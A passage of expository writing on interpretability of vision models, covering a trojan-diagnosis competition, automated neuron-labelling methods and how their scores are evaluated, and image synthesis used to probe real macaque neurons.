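A later competition used the same benchmark. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains challenging. One entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), came third and identified all four additional trojans that the organisers had kept secret. It uses CLIP to relate written concepts to a network's activations and lists the concepts that matter most for a category, so users read words instead of interpreting synthetic images.

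### Automated describers

Programs can now write the labels as well. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) traces their development in vision models. Network Dissection, an early method, could choose only from a fixed set of labelled concepts. Later ones combine concepts, and Linear Explanations can describe a unit as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which would suit units with several meanings. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a description from the images that activate a unit most. MAIA lets a language model run its own experiments, using images it generates or edits. It could, for example, paint out a dog's eyes and check whether the activation falls.

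*LINE* (2026) works in rounds, starting from the unit's activations on 50 images from each of 1,000 categories. A language model proposes labels, the program scores each by the unit's activations for that concept, and a scoreboard of earlier attempts guides the next round. One of the scores is the average activation for the proposed concept, which can reward labels that are too narrow. In the invented example, "dog fur in close-up" might well score as high as the better label that also covers wool and grass, because the average leaves out the responses that the narrower label misses.

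*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* examined 18 such scores with two simple tests. One randomly removes half the images that a correct label covers, which makes the label too narrow, and the other adds images, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score combines the two percentages in the dog-fur example, and AUPRC does something similar across all thresholds.

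The methods that fail include one the paper calls perhaps the most common, in which people look at a unit's top images and say whether the label fits. In the example, "dog fur" and "animal" would both get nine out of nine. Another is a score called AUC, the chance that an image with the feature activates the unit more than one without it. The paper classes the forced-choice experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues as close to AUC. This doesn't invalidate their comparison between synthetic images and photographs, but it is another reason not to treat a high forced-choice score as proof that people know exactly what a unit detects.

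*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that an automatic description of a neuron may add little. The researchers generated explanations of neurons in InternVL 2.5, a model that handles images and text, using five of each neuron's top 20 samples. They then used the explanations to simulate the neurons' activations on five other samples from the same top 20, giving higher scores to more accurate simulations.

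| Neurons | Explained from top samples | Explained from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.185 | 0.154 |

For visual neurons, descriptions based on the strongest samples scored barely better than descriptions based on random ones. Ranking samples within a neuron's top 20 is hard, so low scores are not surprising, and the same descriptions might separate strong activations from weak ones quite well. But the researchers had picked these neurons for high confidence.

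Automated describers make some of the same errors as people and avoid others. A program given only the top images can mistake a hair-texture unit for a dog-fur unit, just as a person can. Because it answers in human words, it also tends to give an unfamiliar feature the nearest familiar name. If another model then decides which photographs fit the label, it may make the same mistake. People recognised the planted triggers more reliably than CLIP did. But a program doesn't get afterimages after 800 patches, as a person can, and it can check a label against 50,000 photographs instead of nine. Being able to test its labels this way may be its main advantage over a person glancing at a picture.

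### Images shown to real neurons

Neuroscientists also synthesise images to activate individual brain cells. They can't compute a gradient through an animal's brain, so some train an artificial network to predict a cell's responses and then optimise an image to increase the predicted response. Others show the animal generated images while recording the cell, and keep the changes that make it fire more. With either method, they can show the animal the finished image and record the cell's response.

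This recording matters because a model of the cell could be wrong, and a strong response confirms that the image drives the cell. For an artificial unit, activation maximisation already provides the equivalent check, since it measures the activation at every step. Neither measurement involves anything a viewer has said about the image.

Cammarata and colleagues mention a team that used a process similar to feature visualisation on a neuron in V4, part of a macaque's visual cortex. One of the images that excited the neuron most was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards. The visualisations of curve detectors contain similar small lines at right angles to the curve, and Cammarata and colleagues offer several explanations for them without clearly favouring one. Someone else might see the macaque's image as a sun, a flower or an eye with lashes. The neuron's strong response supports all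 these readings equally. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to show the monkey a plain circle, the lines without the circle, and photographs of suns and eyes. The researchers who studied macaque face cells did something similar when they shuffled the pieces of their pictures.
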